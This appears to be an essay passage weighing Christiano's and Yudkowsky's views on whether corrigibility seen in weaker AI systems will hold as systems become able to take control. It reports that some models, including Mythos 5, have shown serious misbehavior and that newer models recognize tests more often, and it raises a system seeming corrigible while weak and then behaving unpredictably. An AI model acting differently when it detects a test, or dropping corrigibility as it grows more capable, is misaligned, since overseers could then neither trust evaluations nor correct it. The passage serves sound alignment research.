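How much the overseer has to rely on such guesses depends on what people can learn before AI systems can take control. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano expected "a great deal of evidence" "long in advance" on an important point, whether a system can predict its overseer's objections well enough to be corrigible. More capable systems should be better at this, so if fairly simple systems can already do it well enough, their successors should be able to as well.

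In a passage Christiano quotes, Yudkowsky worries that a system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then develop "extreme or unforeseen behaviors" when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape the system's reasoning itself, rather than being a principle the system considers and might reject. But his prediction excludes inputs unlike those in training, and a handover of control would probably be one of them.

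Both later restated their views. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky warns that events won't naturally unfold at a pace that makes it easy for people to react. The commentary *On AGI Ruin* summarizes his position as being that people get only one chance, and that safety methods that work on weak systems won't work on powerful ones. By 2025, MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, judged in *The Problem* that recent progress seemed to have brought AI with general human abilities within reach.

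Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he expected researchers to learn a great deal beforehand from experiments and small-scale failures. He worried that nothing would force developers to solve the problem before they went ahead.

Each side can cite later events as some support for its view. Mythos 5 and other models have shown serious misbehavior while people could still study it and respond, which is the kind of early evidence Christiano expected. But the newer models' better results are harder to interpret because these models recognize tests more often. This could make the sudden change Yudkowsky predicted harder to foresee, although it isn't such a change itself.

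Researchers can test part of the disagreement by using weaker models to predict how stronger ones will behave and recording the predictions in advance. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they kept their five strongest models for the final test, and their method did about as well as when they divided the models at random. A long series of successful predictions would support Christiano's view, and a sudden failure in a much more capable model would support Yudkowsky's, but every model in the series would still be under human control.
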